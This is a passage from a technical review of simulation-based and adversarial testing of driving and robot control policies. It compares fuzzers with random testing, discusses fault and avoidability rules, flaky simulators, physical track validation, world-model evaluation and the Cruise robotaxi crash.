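Kang and colleagues compared random testing with five fuzzers in a benchmark published in July 2026. They ran each method five times on each of three tasks, for 12 hours per run. In Mountain Car, only the car's starting position varies. In Bipedal Walker, 15 numbers describe the ground a two-legged robot has to cross. In CARLA, the fuzzers could change 63 numbers, including the positions of other vehicles.

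The fuzzers included an updated version of MDPFuzz, which the researchers chose in light of the replicability study. The other four put more emphasis on variety:

- CureFuzz favours situations that a neural network finds hard to predict.
- G-Model trains a generative model on normal starting conditions and then uses it to produce unusual ones.
- SeqDivFuzz stops an episode early if it resembles previous ones.
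- QDFuzz looks for failures with different kinds of behaviour.

The table shows the average number of unique crashes per run, with the number of tests in brackets. All the crashes passed a validity check with a second policy.

| Method | Mountain Car | Bipedal Walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (446,000) | 11,945 (359,000) | 291 (1,909) |
| Random testing | 5,731 (627,000) | 8,026 (445,000) | 157 (2,377) |
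| QDFuzz | 5,455 (453,000) | 7,330 (132,000) | 195 (2,175) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (247,000) | 1,050 (101,000) | 188 (2,380) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (86,000) | 1,000 (87,000) | 140 (2,217) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (87,000) | 97 (7,400) | 77 (2,067) |

Random testing beat four of the five fuzzers on the two simpler tasks and two of the five on CARLA. Kang and colleagues note that earlier studies of such fuzzers often did not compare them with random testing. An engineer relying only on those studies could easily have chosen a sophisticated tool that finds fewer crashes than random testing.

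Much of random testing's success came from speed. On Bipedal Walker, QDFuzz caused a crash in 5.6 percent of its tests, about three times random testing's 1.8 percent. But random testing ran more than three times as many tests in the same 12 hours, so it found slightly more crashes in total. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also discarded starting conditions so readily that they ran out, and both stopped within four hours on Mountain Car and within eight on Bipedal Walker.

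MDPFuzz came first on all three tasks, even though it ran fewer tests than random testing on each of them. Its lead over random testing was 2 percent on Mountain Car, no more than the usual variation between runs. The lead was 49 percent on Bipedal Walker and 85 percent on CARLA.

The CARLA figure is uncertain because MDPFuzz's results varied widely from run to run. Their standard deviation was 55 percent of the average, or about 160 crashes, compared with 7 for random testing. If the runs follow a bell curve, roughly one MDPFuzz run in five would find fewer crashes than the average random run. An engineer who has time for only one 12-hour run would therefore take a risk by relying on MDPFuzz alone.

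### More crashes, fewer kinds

The benchmark counts two crashes as different if either the starting conditions or the path of the episode differs, so "unique" crashes can be almost identical. To measure variety, Kang and colleagues also grouped the crashes by how the episode unfolded. On CARLA, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes fell into an average of 2.0 groups, while random testing's 157 fell into 6.2. SeqDivFuzz found the fewest crashes but covered 8.4 groups, and G-Model covered the most, 10.4.

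Two groups is the lowest count in the results, and probably the lowest the grouping method can produce, so MDPFuzz's crashes may effectively have been all of one kind. A search that repeatedly makes small changes to promising cases will tend to stay close to the first weakness it finds. On Bipedal Walker, the difference was smaller, with 13.0 groups for MDPFuzz and 15.8 for random testing.

The groups are only a rough guide to the causes of crashes. The researchers examined a few of the walker's falls. Those in one group were forward falls at low speed and those in another were backward falls after the robot failed to recover its balance, and an engineer would probably want to know about both.

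Variety in starting conditions is a poor measure of variety in behaviour. In CARLA, MDPFuzz made the car crash in similar ways from different starting conditions. When the researchers grouped the crashes by starting conditions rather than by behaviour, MDPFuzz covered 4.0 groups and random testing covered 2.0, which reversed the ranking.

The methods' crashes had almost no starting conditions in common. Kang and colleagues conclude that each method explores a different area, and they recommend combining a fast fuzzer such as MDPFuzz with one that seeks variety, such as QDFuzz. The differences in behaviour groups support this sensible advice, but the lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. Each starting condition contains 15 or 63 numbers, so two runs of random testing would also have very few crashes in common. The right comparison is with the overlap between repeated runs of a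 single method.

In another experiment, the crashes from different methods looked much more alike. The researchers trained a monitor to recognise an approaching fall from 25 consecutive steps of the walker's movements. When trained on one method's crashes and tested on another's, the monitor was right at least 93 percent of the time. However, the crash examples came from the last 25 steps before the fall, and a walker that is already losing its balance may look much the same whatever the cause.

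### Repairing a policy with the crashes

The original *MDPFuzz* paper reported that retraining the ACAS Xu networks on crashes found by the fuzzer reduced the number it found in 12 hours from 139 to 29. Because the test used the same fuzzer before and after retraining, it could not show whether the networks had become safer in general or only in the situations that MDPFuzz tends to create.

Kang and colleagues tested this on Bipedal Walker. They retrained the policy separately on each method's crashes, mixed with ordinary experience, then ran all six methods against each repaired policy. The table shows the change in the number of crashes found, so negative values are improvements.

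| Policy retrained on crashes from | Tested by the same method | Tested by random testing | Tested by MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% | +30.7% |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | −19.5% |
| G-Model | −14.1% | +27.6% | +15.3% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | −6.7% |
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% | −24.5% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +47.8% | +26.1% |

QDFuzz seemed to produce the best repair when the researchers tested the repaired policy with QDFuzz itself, but random testing and MDPFuzz both found more crashes in that policy than in the original. In 12 of the 30 pairings where one method supplied the crashes for the repair and a different method tested it, the repair made the result worse.

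SeqDivFuzz was the only method whose crashes improved the policy against all six testers. It also found the fewest crashes of any fuzzer, with 85 in the run that supplied the training data, compared with 8,952 for MDPFuzz. The number of crashes a method finds is therefore a poor guide to how useful they are for repair. Kang and colleagues think SeqDivFuzz's crashes helped more because it had removed the redundant ones. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately. Retraining on 85 varied crashes from MDPFuzz would have been one way to do so.

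The researchers also ran the original policy and each repaired policy on the same 1,000 randomly chosen starting conditions. The original failed in 1.6 percent of them. The failure rate fell to 1.3 percent after training on crashes found by MDPFuzz or G-Model, but rose to 1.9 percent with crashes from QDFuzz and 2.6 percent with crashes from random testing. Since 1.6 percent is only 16 failures, the smaller changes could easily be chance. Each repaired policy also failed in some cases that the original had handled, which made up about 1 to 2 percent of the test set.

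### When guidance is worth its cost

The theory of targeted testing gives a simple rule for the trade-off between speed and guidance. Suppose simulating a test takes c seconds and choosing it takes another g seconds. If a guided test fails with probability d and a random test with probability r, guidance finds more failures in the same amount of time when

d/r > 1 + g/c.

On Bipedal Walker, a random test took about 0.10 seconds and a QDFuzz test about 0.33. If the whole difference was time spent choosing the test, QDFuzz needed a failure rate about 3.4 times that of random testing to find failures as quickly, and it achieved 3.1 times. On CARLA, where a random test took about 18 seconds, a 1.3 percent increase in the failure rate would make up for an extra 0.23 seconds per test. The same calculation explains why G-Model ran less than a quarter as many tests as random testing on Bipedal Walker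 but the same number on CARLA, where it also found more crashes. Slow simulation similarly favours DreamTest's time-consuming world models.

Guidance should also help more when the starting conditions have many dimensions. In Mountain Car, only the starting position varies, and random testing covers it densely within minutes, so a search has little left to find. With 63 dimensions, random tests are far apart, and a search that stays near a promising case can reach failures they miss. The benchmark supports this, but its results don't show how much of the effect is due to many dimensions and how much to slow simulation, because CARLA has both.

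Guided search has more room to improve on random testing when failures are rare. The CARLA policy failed in 7 percent of random tests, so no guided search could raise its failure rate more than about 14-fold. The 2018 humanoid search had far more room for improvement, but it also used a predictor trained on earlier failures. In Lunar Lander, the fuzzers gained nothing over random testing, even though failures were rarer there than on any of the other six tasks in the replicability study.

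Those fuzzers lacked informative feedback, a signal that gets stronger as a test comes closer to a failure. Before starting a long search, an engineer can check whether a signal is informative by running a few hundred random tests and seeing whether it rises as episodes come closer to failing. On the left-turn route, this check might have shown that bringing the cars closer together did not make a collision more likely.

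## Which simulated failures count as weaknesses

A tester who reports 500 simulated crashes may have found 500 weaknesses, one, or none. Some crashes are impossible to avoid, many result from the same mistake, and some don't happen again when the simulator reruns the test. Unavoidable crashes are a particular problem for adversarial testing, because an adversary searches for situations that produce crashes, and a situation with no safe way out always produces one.

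### Whether any controller could have stopped

Suppose an obstacle appears in front of a car travelling at speed v. The car covers a distance vτ before its brakes act, where τ is the reaction time. It then needs v²/(2b) to stop, where b is its deceleration. If it cannot steer around the obstacle, it hits it whenever the gap is shorter than

d = vτ + v²/(2b).

The table gives this distance for a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h).

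| Reaction time | Deceleration | Gap needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 m/s² | 33 m |
| 0.1 seconds | 6 m/s² | 35 m |
| 1.02 seconds | 6 m/s² | 54 m |
| 1.02 seconds, slippery road | 3.9 m/s² | 72 m |

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measured the longer reaction time in the open-source system Autoware as it merged into a roundabout, and notes that three quarters of human drivers react faster.

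No controller can stop this car in less than 33 metres, so a crash at 25 metres doesn't show whether the controller is good at avoiding crashes. A crash at 45 metres is harder to classify. On a dry road, a controller that reacts in a tenth of a second would stop in time, but one that takes a second would not. Whether the crash counts as a weakness therefore depends on how fast the tester thinks a competent controller should react.

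Whether a failure was avoidable also depends on how far back in the episode we look. One second before the imitation follower's crashes in the 2020 experiment, probably nothing could have prevented them, but a better driver would not have been going so fast. The test is fair if a competent controller could have completed the whole episode without crashing.

### Rules for assigning fault

Many testers ask who caused the crash instead of whether the tested car could have avoided it. The best-known formal answer is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. For two cars in one lane, it defines a safe following distance:

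d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max).

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max. A rear car that keeps this distance and responds as required will not hit a front car that brakes no harder than b_max. A rear car that follows more closely and hits the front car is at fault. Other rules cover cases such as reckless cut-ins.

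The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed limits. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, a = 2 metres per second squared and b_max = 6 metres per second squared. If the rear car has to brake at 4 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 60 metres. If it has to brake at 6, the distance falls to about 20 metres. A car following at 30 metres therefore breaks the rule only under the first assumption.

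Driving benchmarks often use simpler rules based on positions at the moment of impact. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) counts a car as at fault if it drives into a vehicle ahead of it, but never if it is stationary or hit from behind. A computer can apply these rules to thousands of crashes, but they don't account for how long the vehicle ahead had been there, so a car can be at fault for hitting one that cut in a fraction of a second earlier. A car that brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind is not at fault under these rules.

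### Are critical scenarios unfair?

Li and colleagues argue that many methods of generating critical scenarios reject vehicles unfairly, because they create dangerous situations without first determining what the tested car can do. They collected results from studies of who was responsible for simulated crashes.

| Source of the scenarios | Crashes | Tested car not responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts, other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 100% |
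| AV-Fuzzer, whose vehicles react to the tested car | 192 | 79% |
| DriveFuzz, whose vehicles follow set paths | 31 | 32% |
| Random starts in the CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 24% |

For opponents trained by reinforcement learning, the share ranged from 5.9 to 36.7 percent. Random tests can evidently be unfair too, so a comparison has to apply the same filter to both methods. Suppose an adversary causes 200 crashes and random testing causes 100. If the tested car is not responsible for 79 percent of the adversary's crashes and 24 percent of the random ones, the adversary has found 42 failures that count and random testing has found 76. The two percentages come from different studies, so this example shows only that a fault filter can reverse a result.

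Li and colleagues limit their analysis to what they call nominal conditions, in which everyone else obeys the traffic rules. Real drivers run red lights and cut in too closely, and a car that can't cope with them is dangerous whoever is legally to blame. The EU's cut-in rule likewise applies even though the other driver created the danger. By that standard, a crash that a good controller would have avoided is a valid failure even if another vehicle was to blame. The 151 AV-Fuzzer crashes blamed on other vehicles include an unknown number of these.

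The argument about unfairness is therefore strongest for situations that are physically impossible to survive, and much weaker for those that are merely someone else's fault. Testers should filter failures by fault if they want to know whether the car itself breaks the rules, and by avoidability if they want to know how safe its passengers are.

Even when a collision is unavoidable, a good controller can make it less severe than a bad one would. If the obstacle in the earlier example appears 30 metres ahead, a car that brakes at once hits it at 6.3 metres per second, while one that takes 1.02 seconds to react hits it at 16.9. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) measures severity by how much the impact changes the car's velocity, because two policies can have the same crash rate even if one has minor bumps in car parks and the other has violent collisions.

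### Keeping the opponent realistic

Testers can also prevent unfair crashes by restricting the adversary beforehand. Kuutti and colleagues capped the lead car's braking and acceleration, and Shi and colleagues limited how quickly the disturbances to their robot could change. Adaptive Stress Testing gives improbable actions a lower score.

Limiting each of an adversary's actions still allows very unlikely sequences of them. If a lead car normally makes one emergency stop an hour, and the stops are independent, the chance of five or more in one five-minute episode is about one in 32 million. An adversary controlling the lead car can make all five stops without exceeding its braking limit. If the follower crashes, that may still count as a weakness, because a competent follower could handle repeated hard braking, but it is less urgent than a crash after a single stop.

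Li and colleagues suggest the stricter restriction of using only scenarios in which the tested car has to give way. If the other vehicles obey the traffic rules and leave the tested car enough room at the start, they can then follow fixed paths, and a collision is the tested car's responsibility. This makes fault easy to determine, but it excludes reckless drivers and cases where the tested car has priority and someone else ignores it.

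### Giving the test to a second policy

Nobody can calculate whether a safe response exists in a complex simulation, so Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy passed the same test. The second policies failed none of the random tests on Mountain Car and Bipedal Walker, and 2.5 percent on CARLA. The tested policies failed 1.1 percent on Mountain Car, 1.6 percent on Bipedal Walker and 7.2 percent on CARLA.

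If the simulator behaves consistently, a pass by the second policy proves that the test is possible. If both policies fail, the test may be impossible or just very hard, and the check discards it either way. On CARLA's random tests, the check could discard up to 35 percent (2.5/7.2) of the tested policy's failures, if the second policy failed only where the tested policy also did. It could discard an even larger share of the failures found by an adversary that concentrates on hard cases.

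The discarded cases may include the most important ones. Two policies that learned from similar data could share a weakness, such as failing to detect pedestrians whose clothes match the background, and the check would then remove every crash it caused. Li and colleagues make the same objection to reference controllers and automated solvers, which can miss manageable cases that they can't solve themselves. Their method of calculating the hardest manageable case avoids this problem for simple crossings and merges, but it would not work for a robot on rough ground. Trying several different policies on each case, and counting the failure as a weakness if any of them passes, would recover some of the discarded cases.

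Two controllers are also hard to compare when the opponent reacts to them. If the lead car responds to the follower, a second follower that keeps a larger gap will meet different manoeuvres and may never face the dangerous one. Replaying the lead car's recorded path gives both followers the same manoeuvres, but the lead car can then no longer respond to either. Hiding the opponent from the tested policy, as Gleave and colleagues did with their simulated runner, avoids this problem because it compares the policy with itself instead of with a second controller.

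### Counting kinds of failure

To count kinds of failure, researchers usually turn each failure into a list of numbers and group similar lists. The numbers can describe the starting conditions, such as the positions of other vehicles (input clustering), or what happened during the episode (trajectory clustering). For trajectory clustering, Xu and colleagues recorded the car's position at every step for Parking, the height of the robot's torso for Humanoid, and the car's distance from the middle of the road for DonkeyCar.

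They then applied k-means, a standard grouping algorithm. It places k centres among the failures, assigns each failure to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The tester has to choose k, and a common guide is the silhouette score. For each failure, let a be its average distance from the rest of its own group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. The score is

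s = (b − a)/max(a, b),

which is close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart.

Kang and colleagues accept more groups only if the score improves by 20 percent. If this means a relative improvement, a division into two groups that scores above 0.83 can never be replaced by three, because the score cannot exceed 1. This may be one reason so many group counts in their benchmark are exactly 2.0, including MDPFuzz's on CARLA.

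Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis for every k from 2 to 40 instead of choosing one value. When each method ranked random candidates on DonkeyCar, several rivals covered more groups than DreamTest at small values of k, but DreamTest covered the most at larger ones. Results for a single k could therefore have favored either DreamTest or its rivals, depending on the value chosen.

Larger values of k also favour whichever method finds more failures. Suppose two methods find equally varied failures, spread at random over k equally likely groups. A method with n failures covers

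k[1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ]

groups on average. With k = 2, both 6 and 12 failures cover about two groups. With k = 40, 6 failures cover 5.6 groups and 12 failures cover 10.5. At that point, the measure of variety has nearly turned back into a count of failures. To compare variety alone, a tester could draw the same number of failures from each method before grouping them.

#### Groups and causes

Neither kind of clustering guarantees that different groups have different causes. A follower with one weakness can crash on a bend in one test and on a straight in the next, which puts the two crashes far apart in starting conditions. If the same mistake causes a fall at step 80 in one episode and at step 160 in another, a step-by-step comparison of the trajectories may also show a large difference. Xu and colleagues pad shorter episodes with zeros, which increases that difference.

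Failures with different causes can also end up in the same group. Kang and colleagues give the example of a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions, once because it misjudged the situation and once because it responded too slowly. This is a good reason to examine causes, but they don't consider causes when they count unique crashes.

Changing one part of a failed test at a time gives better evidence of which parts were necessary for the failure. If a follower still crashes after the tester replaces the wet road with a dry one, the wet road was not necessary for the crash. Delta debugging automates this by removing parts of a failing test and keeping the shorter version whenever it still fails. The method relies on the same test giving the same result each time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) addresses systems whose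 results can vary between runs, including a robot policy that can act differently given the same instruction and starting arrangement.

### Failures that do not recur

Programmers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others when nothing has changed. Flaky tests are common in driving simulators. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran each of 1,000 random tests ten times in four set-ups, and each of 100 tests ten times in a slower one. The table gives the share of tests whose verdict changed at least once.

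| Simulator and driving system | Keeping the lane | Avoiding other vehicles | Avoiding fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, TransFuser (end-to-end) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| BeamNG, lane keeping on an empty road | 0.9% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

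Flakiness rates vary so much that a tester has to measure them for each set-up. A simple task needs few repeats, but a single run in the fourth set-up is nearly meaningless.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found a similar problem in a newer version of CARLA with a stronger end-to-end driver. Over ten runs, 96 of 220 benchmark scenarios (43.6 percent) gave varying results. They counted any change in the number of violations, so a scenario was flaky even if the car always failed but ran one red light in some runs and two in others. At most 43.6 percent of scenarios therefore switched between pass and fail. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied, but the driver and scenarios were also different.

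In CARLA, 217 of the 220 scenarios began to diverge between runs within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause is how the simulator sets up a scenario. These small differences then grew. In some runs of one scenario, a neighbouring car pulled ahead of the tested car before cutting in, causing a severe collision. In other runs, the neighbouring car cut in while still behind, and the tested car recovered from a milder impact.

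#### What repeated runs are for

A failure that happens in three runs out of ten may still be a weakness. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests and found only one with a physically impossible run, in which the streets disappeared from under the car. In 11 others, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning around. The remaining 28 showed ordinary variations, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and narrowly missed it in others. A real car would also meet small variations, so discarding such tests would hide real failures. Reporting how often each one fails makes more sense.

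Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a test's true failure rate. If the test fails in three of them, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 percent. A test that fails 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of passing all ten.

Repeating every test is also a poor way to find new failures. Amini and colleagues ran 1,000 tests of Pylot's distance to other vehicles once each, and 19 failed. When they ran each test ten times and counted it as failing if any run failed, the total rose to 66. Using those 10,000 runs for different tests would have produced about 190 failures at the single-run rate.

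Repeating only the tests that fail takes much less time than repeating them all. Suppose 20 tests out of 10,000 always fail and the others each fail 1 percent of the time. Running every test once gives about 120 failures. Running each of those ten more times takes 1,200 episodes and clearly separates the 20 from the rest. In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA scenarios took about 13 minutes each. At that rate, repeating all 10,000 tests ten times would take more than two years on one machine, while repeating only the failures ten times would take 11 days.

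Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before an experiment to see how flaky the set-up is. At five minutes per run, this takes 25 hours. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead runs tests in two simulators and gives priority to those with the same outcome in both, on the assumption that these tests are less likely to be flaky. The assumption is reasonable, but the method may give low priority to a real failure that only the more realistic simulator can reproduce.

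Flakiness also weakens the check with a second policy. Suppose two equally good policies each crash in 30 percent of runs of the same test. When the first crashes, the second still has a 70 percent chance of passing, so a single run would usually make the second look better. Kang and colleagues used the same version of CARLA as Osikowicz and colleagues, so some of their crashes may have passed the check by luck. Comparing the two policies' failure rates over repeated runs would avoid this.

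### Verdicts and human judgement

People dispute the results of some pass/fail rules. One of the most common rules in simulated driving tests is that the car fails if it leaves its lane or the road, according to *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles Safety Testing* (2026). *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024) compared this rule with people's impressions. Participants thought passing tests were safer than failing ones, so the rule captures part of what people mean by safety. But they also felt safer when they could control the car's speed, and their ratings varied with how immersive the simulation was, so human ratings are an unreliable replacement for the rule.

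*AutoMT* (2025) tests whether a car changes its behaviour appropriately when the scenario changes, for instance by slowing down when snow is added. In a user study, participants agreed with the automated verdict in 66.2 percent of cases. In 14.8 percent, the test reported a violation that participants rejected, and in 19 percent it missed one that they saw.

The automated test's results look weaker than the strong performance the paper describes. The test reported violations in 44.1 percent of cases, and people saw them in 48.3 percent. Two judges picking cases at random at those rates would agree about half the time. The test also missed 39 percent of the violations that people saw.

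People didn't agree much with one another either. Their agreement score was 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human judgement therefore can't settle most of the disputed cases, and a different panel might have decided many of them differently. People are much less likely to disagree about whether two cars collided than about how much a car should slow down in snow, so counting avoidable collisions gives better evidence of weakness than counting violations of softer rules.

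## Evidence from physical tests and deployed vehicles

A crash found in simulation might never happen to a real machine, even if it is avoidable and recurs every time the test is rerun, because the simulator may model the sensors, timing or physics incorrectly. Testers have to repeat the test on hardware to find out whether a real machine would also crash.

### Simulated failures on a test track

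Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a real car running Apollo on a test track in California. The car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. Three numbers define a test: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The researchers built a detailed copy of the track in a simulator, drew 1,294 sets of values at random and ran them all. In about 2 percent, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which counted as unsafe. (The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre.)

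They then chose seven of these tests and ran them 23 times on the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, 62.5 percent of the runs predicted to be unsafe were unsafe, and 93.3 percent of those predicted to be safe were safe. In one run, the driving software, Apollo, failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. If the simulator's predictions were unrelated to the track results, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure implies, because the 23 runs repeat only seven tests.

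Simulation saved a lot of work. Setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and roughly 25 runs took another half day. If the car failed as rarely on the track as it did in simulation, random track tests would produce an unsafe case about once in 50 runs. When tests that had failed in simulation were run on the track, the car failed in more than half of the runs.

The distances in simulation and on the track agreed much less closely than the verdicts did. In one test, the car's closest distance to the pedestrian was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in one track run. In another, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. Some of this variation came from the equipment, which required a person to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator could pick good track tests but could not support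 guarantees about the real car.

The researchers drew the values at random, so this experiment tested the simulator but not adversarial search. A search that uses feedback is a harder test of a simulator.

### How a search can collect simulator errors

An adversary can exploit a flaw in the simulator as easily as a flaw in the policy. Suppose the simulator wrongly shows a failure in one in every 100 tests that the real machine would pass. If the policy fails in one test out of 20 on the real machine, then 1,000 random tests in the simulator give about 50 real failures and 10 false ones, so about 84 percent of the failures would recur on hardware. If the policy fails in one test out of 1,000, the same number of tests gives about one real failure and 10 false ones, and only about 9 percent of the failures would recur.

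The same simulator therefore becomes a less reliable source of failures as the policy improves. This is a problem for adversarial testing because its theoretical advantage is greatest for policies that rarely fail. An adversary that learns to exploit one simulator flaw could do even worse than these figures, since it would exploit the same flaw in test after test.

Testing a few failures of each kind on hardware would show whether they also occur outside simulation. The attack on the four-legged robot made the real robot lose its balance, as it had in simulation, but the experiment covered only one kind of attack.

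### Predicting a robot's failures from edited images

Robot arms that work from camera images are hard to simulate, because the policy may react to lighting, shadows or the colour of a tablecloth. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, avoided simulating the robot at all. Their method takes camera images from ordinary episodes and uses an image-editing model to change one thing, for instance by adding a person near the table. It then measures how far each edited image lies from the training images, as represented inside the policy's own network. Images beyond a threshold count as anomalies, and the predicted success rate is

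1 − (anomalies / edited images).

Both policies in the experiment grasped the right object in about 65 percent of ordinary trials, so the researchers set the threshold to flag about 35 percent of ordinary images as anomalous. If the method then flags 90 percent of images after a change in table height, it predicts a success rate of 10 percent.

The researchers checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on a real arm, with at least 20 trials of each policy in each of 12 changed conditions. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65 percent to about 10 percent, while a person standing nearby made little difference. The method had predicted this contrast. Over all 12 conditions, the rank correlation between predicted and measured success was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, and the average errors were 10 and 19 percentage points,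 respectively.

Majumdar and colleagues describe 19 points as roughly within the noise of 20 trials, which seems generous. If the true success rate is 50 percent, the result of 20 trials will differ from it by about 9 points on average, and by less if the true rate is higher or lower. The first policy's predictions were therefore about as accurate as the experiment could detect, but the second policy's were clearly imperfect.

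The team then collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the first policy was predicted to perform worst, and retrained it. Its success rate in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold, and it also improved under other lighting and background colours. Without a comparison policy retrained on as much data from other conditions, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from choosing the conditions well.

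People still chose the 12 conditions, so the method ranks conditions they already suspected and doesn't search for new ones. It also misses any change that doesn't show up in a camera image, such as a heavier object.

### Testing robots inside generated video

A learned world model can also replace the simulator for a whole episode. The model generates only what the robot's cameras would show, and the real policy responds to each image, whereas DreamTest's model also predicted the policy's actions.

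*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) compares such a model, built from Google's video generator Veo, with more than 1,600 real trials. Eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot attempted five tasks in familiar scenes, and the model ranked the versions accurately. The team then edited the scenes by changing the background, adding a small or large soft toy, or replacing the object the robot had to handle. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that success would fall most with a new object and least with the toys. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but with so few conditions, a high correlation can be partly due to luck.

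The team also generated scenes containing hazards. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside when told to close it. Both behaviours recurred when the researchers set up the scenes with real props. Looking for such failures on hardware first would be dangerous. The paper gives examples but no confirmation rate, so readers can't tell how many of the predicted hazards would turn out to be false.

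Several groups reported comparisons of this kind in 2026:

- *PlayWorld* (2026) ran 20 real and 50 simulated trials for each policy and found a correlation of 0.88. The predicted mix of failure types also broadly matched the real one.
- *ProWorld* (2026), which feeds the robot's predicted joint positions back to the policy along with the images, reached 0.95 for three policies on four tasks.
- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reached 0.983 for six policies, each with 90 real sessions. Its model received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the policy apparently never had to react to a generated image. That makes the task easier and the test closer to an offline one.

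A model's predicted success rates can correlate highly with the real ones and still be badly wrong. If a model predicted half the real success rate for every policy, the correlation would be 1. The Veo model's predictions were too low, so engineers relying on it would investigate some failures that don't exist. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both of the models tested made the tasks look easier than they were, which is the more dangerous error because it hides failures. That comparison used only five real trials for each task and policy. A survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), concludes that such models are useful for ranking policies even when their success rates don't match reality.

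Most of these results concern averages over many episodes. Adversarial testing is more demanding because a particular failure in the model must also happen on the robot. In one episode generated by Veo, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another, and a search for failures could easily learn to provoke such glitches. The episodes also lasted only eight seconds, too short to show failures that build up slowly.

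### Cruise's collision in San Francisco

Deployed vehicles provide evidence of failures that testing missed, but they rarely show what testing was done. In 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise held state permits to carry paying passengers in San Francisco without a driver in the car. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

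In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the crash from two investigation reports. A learned predictor calculated that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time, so the robotaxi accelerated towards the crosswalk while she was still in its lane. The system then predicted that her path and the other car's could meet, but it didn't account for a collision between them. After they collided, the system lost track of her. The robotaxi could still have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Its collision detector then misclassified the impact as one from the side, and the robotaxi pulled over when it should have stayed still.

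The dragging is clearly a valid failure, since any controller could have avoided it by not moving. The first impact is harder to judge, because a computer could have stopped in time but a human driver probably couldn't have reacted that fast.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers only the collision detector, in 950 vehicles. After the crash, the company spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations of similar circumstances. It estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The updated detector would have kept the car stationary. The recall report doesn't describe the tests the software passed before its release, and the law firm's investigation that Cruise (2024) made public did not cover the company's safety processes.

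At the estimated rate, ordinary driving would be an impractical way to find the fault. Whether an adversary would have found it depends on what the adversary could control. An adversary driving the neighbouring car could have hit a simulated pedestrian, but the simulator's developers would also have had to think of modelling how a person is thrown and what the sensors register when someone is under the car. According to Koopman, staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian. The company simulated similar circumstances afterwards, so the main obstacle may have been that nobody had thought to include them before.

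### Waymo and school buses

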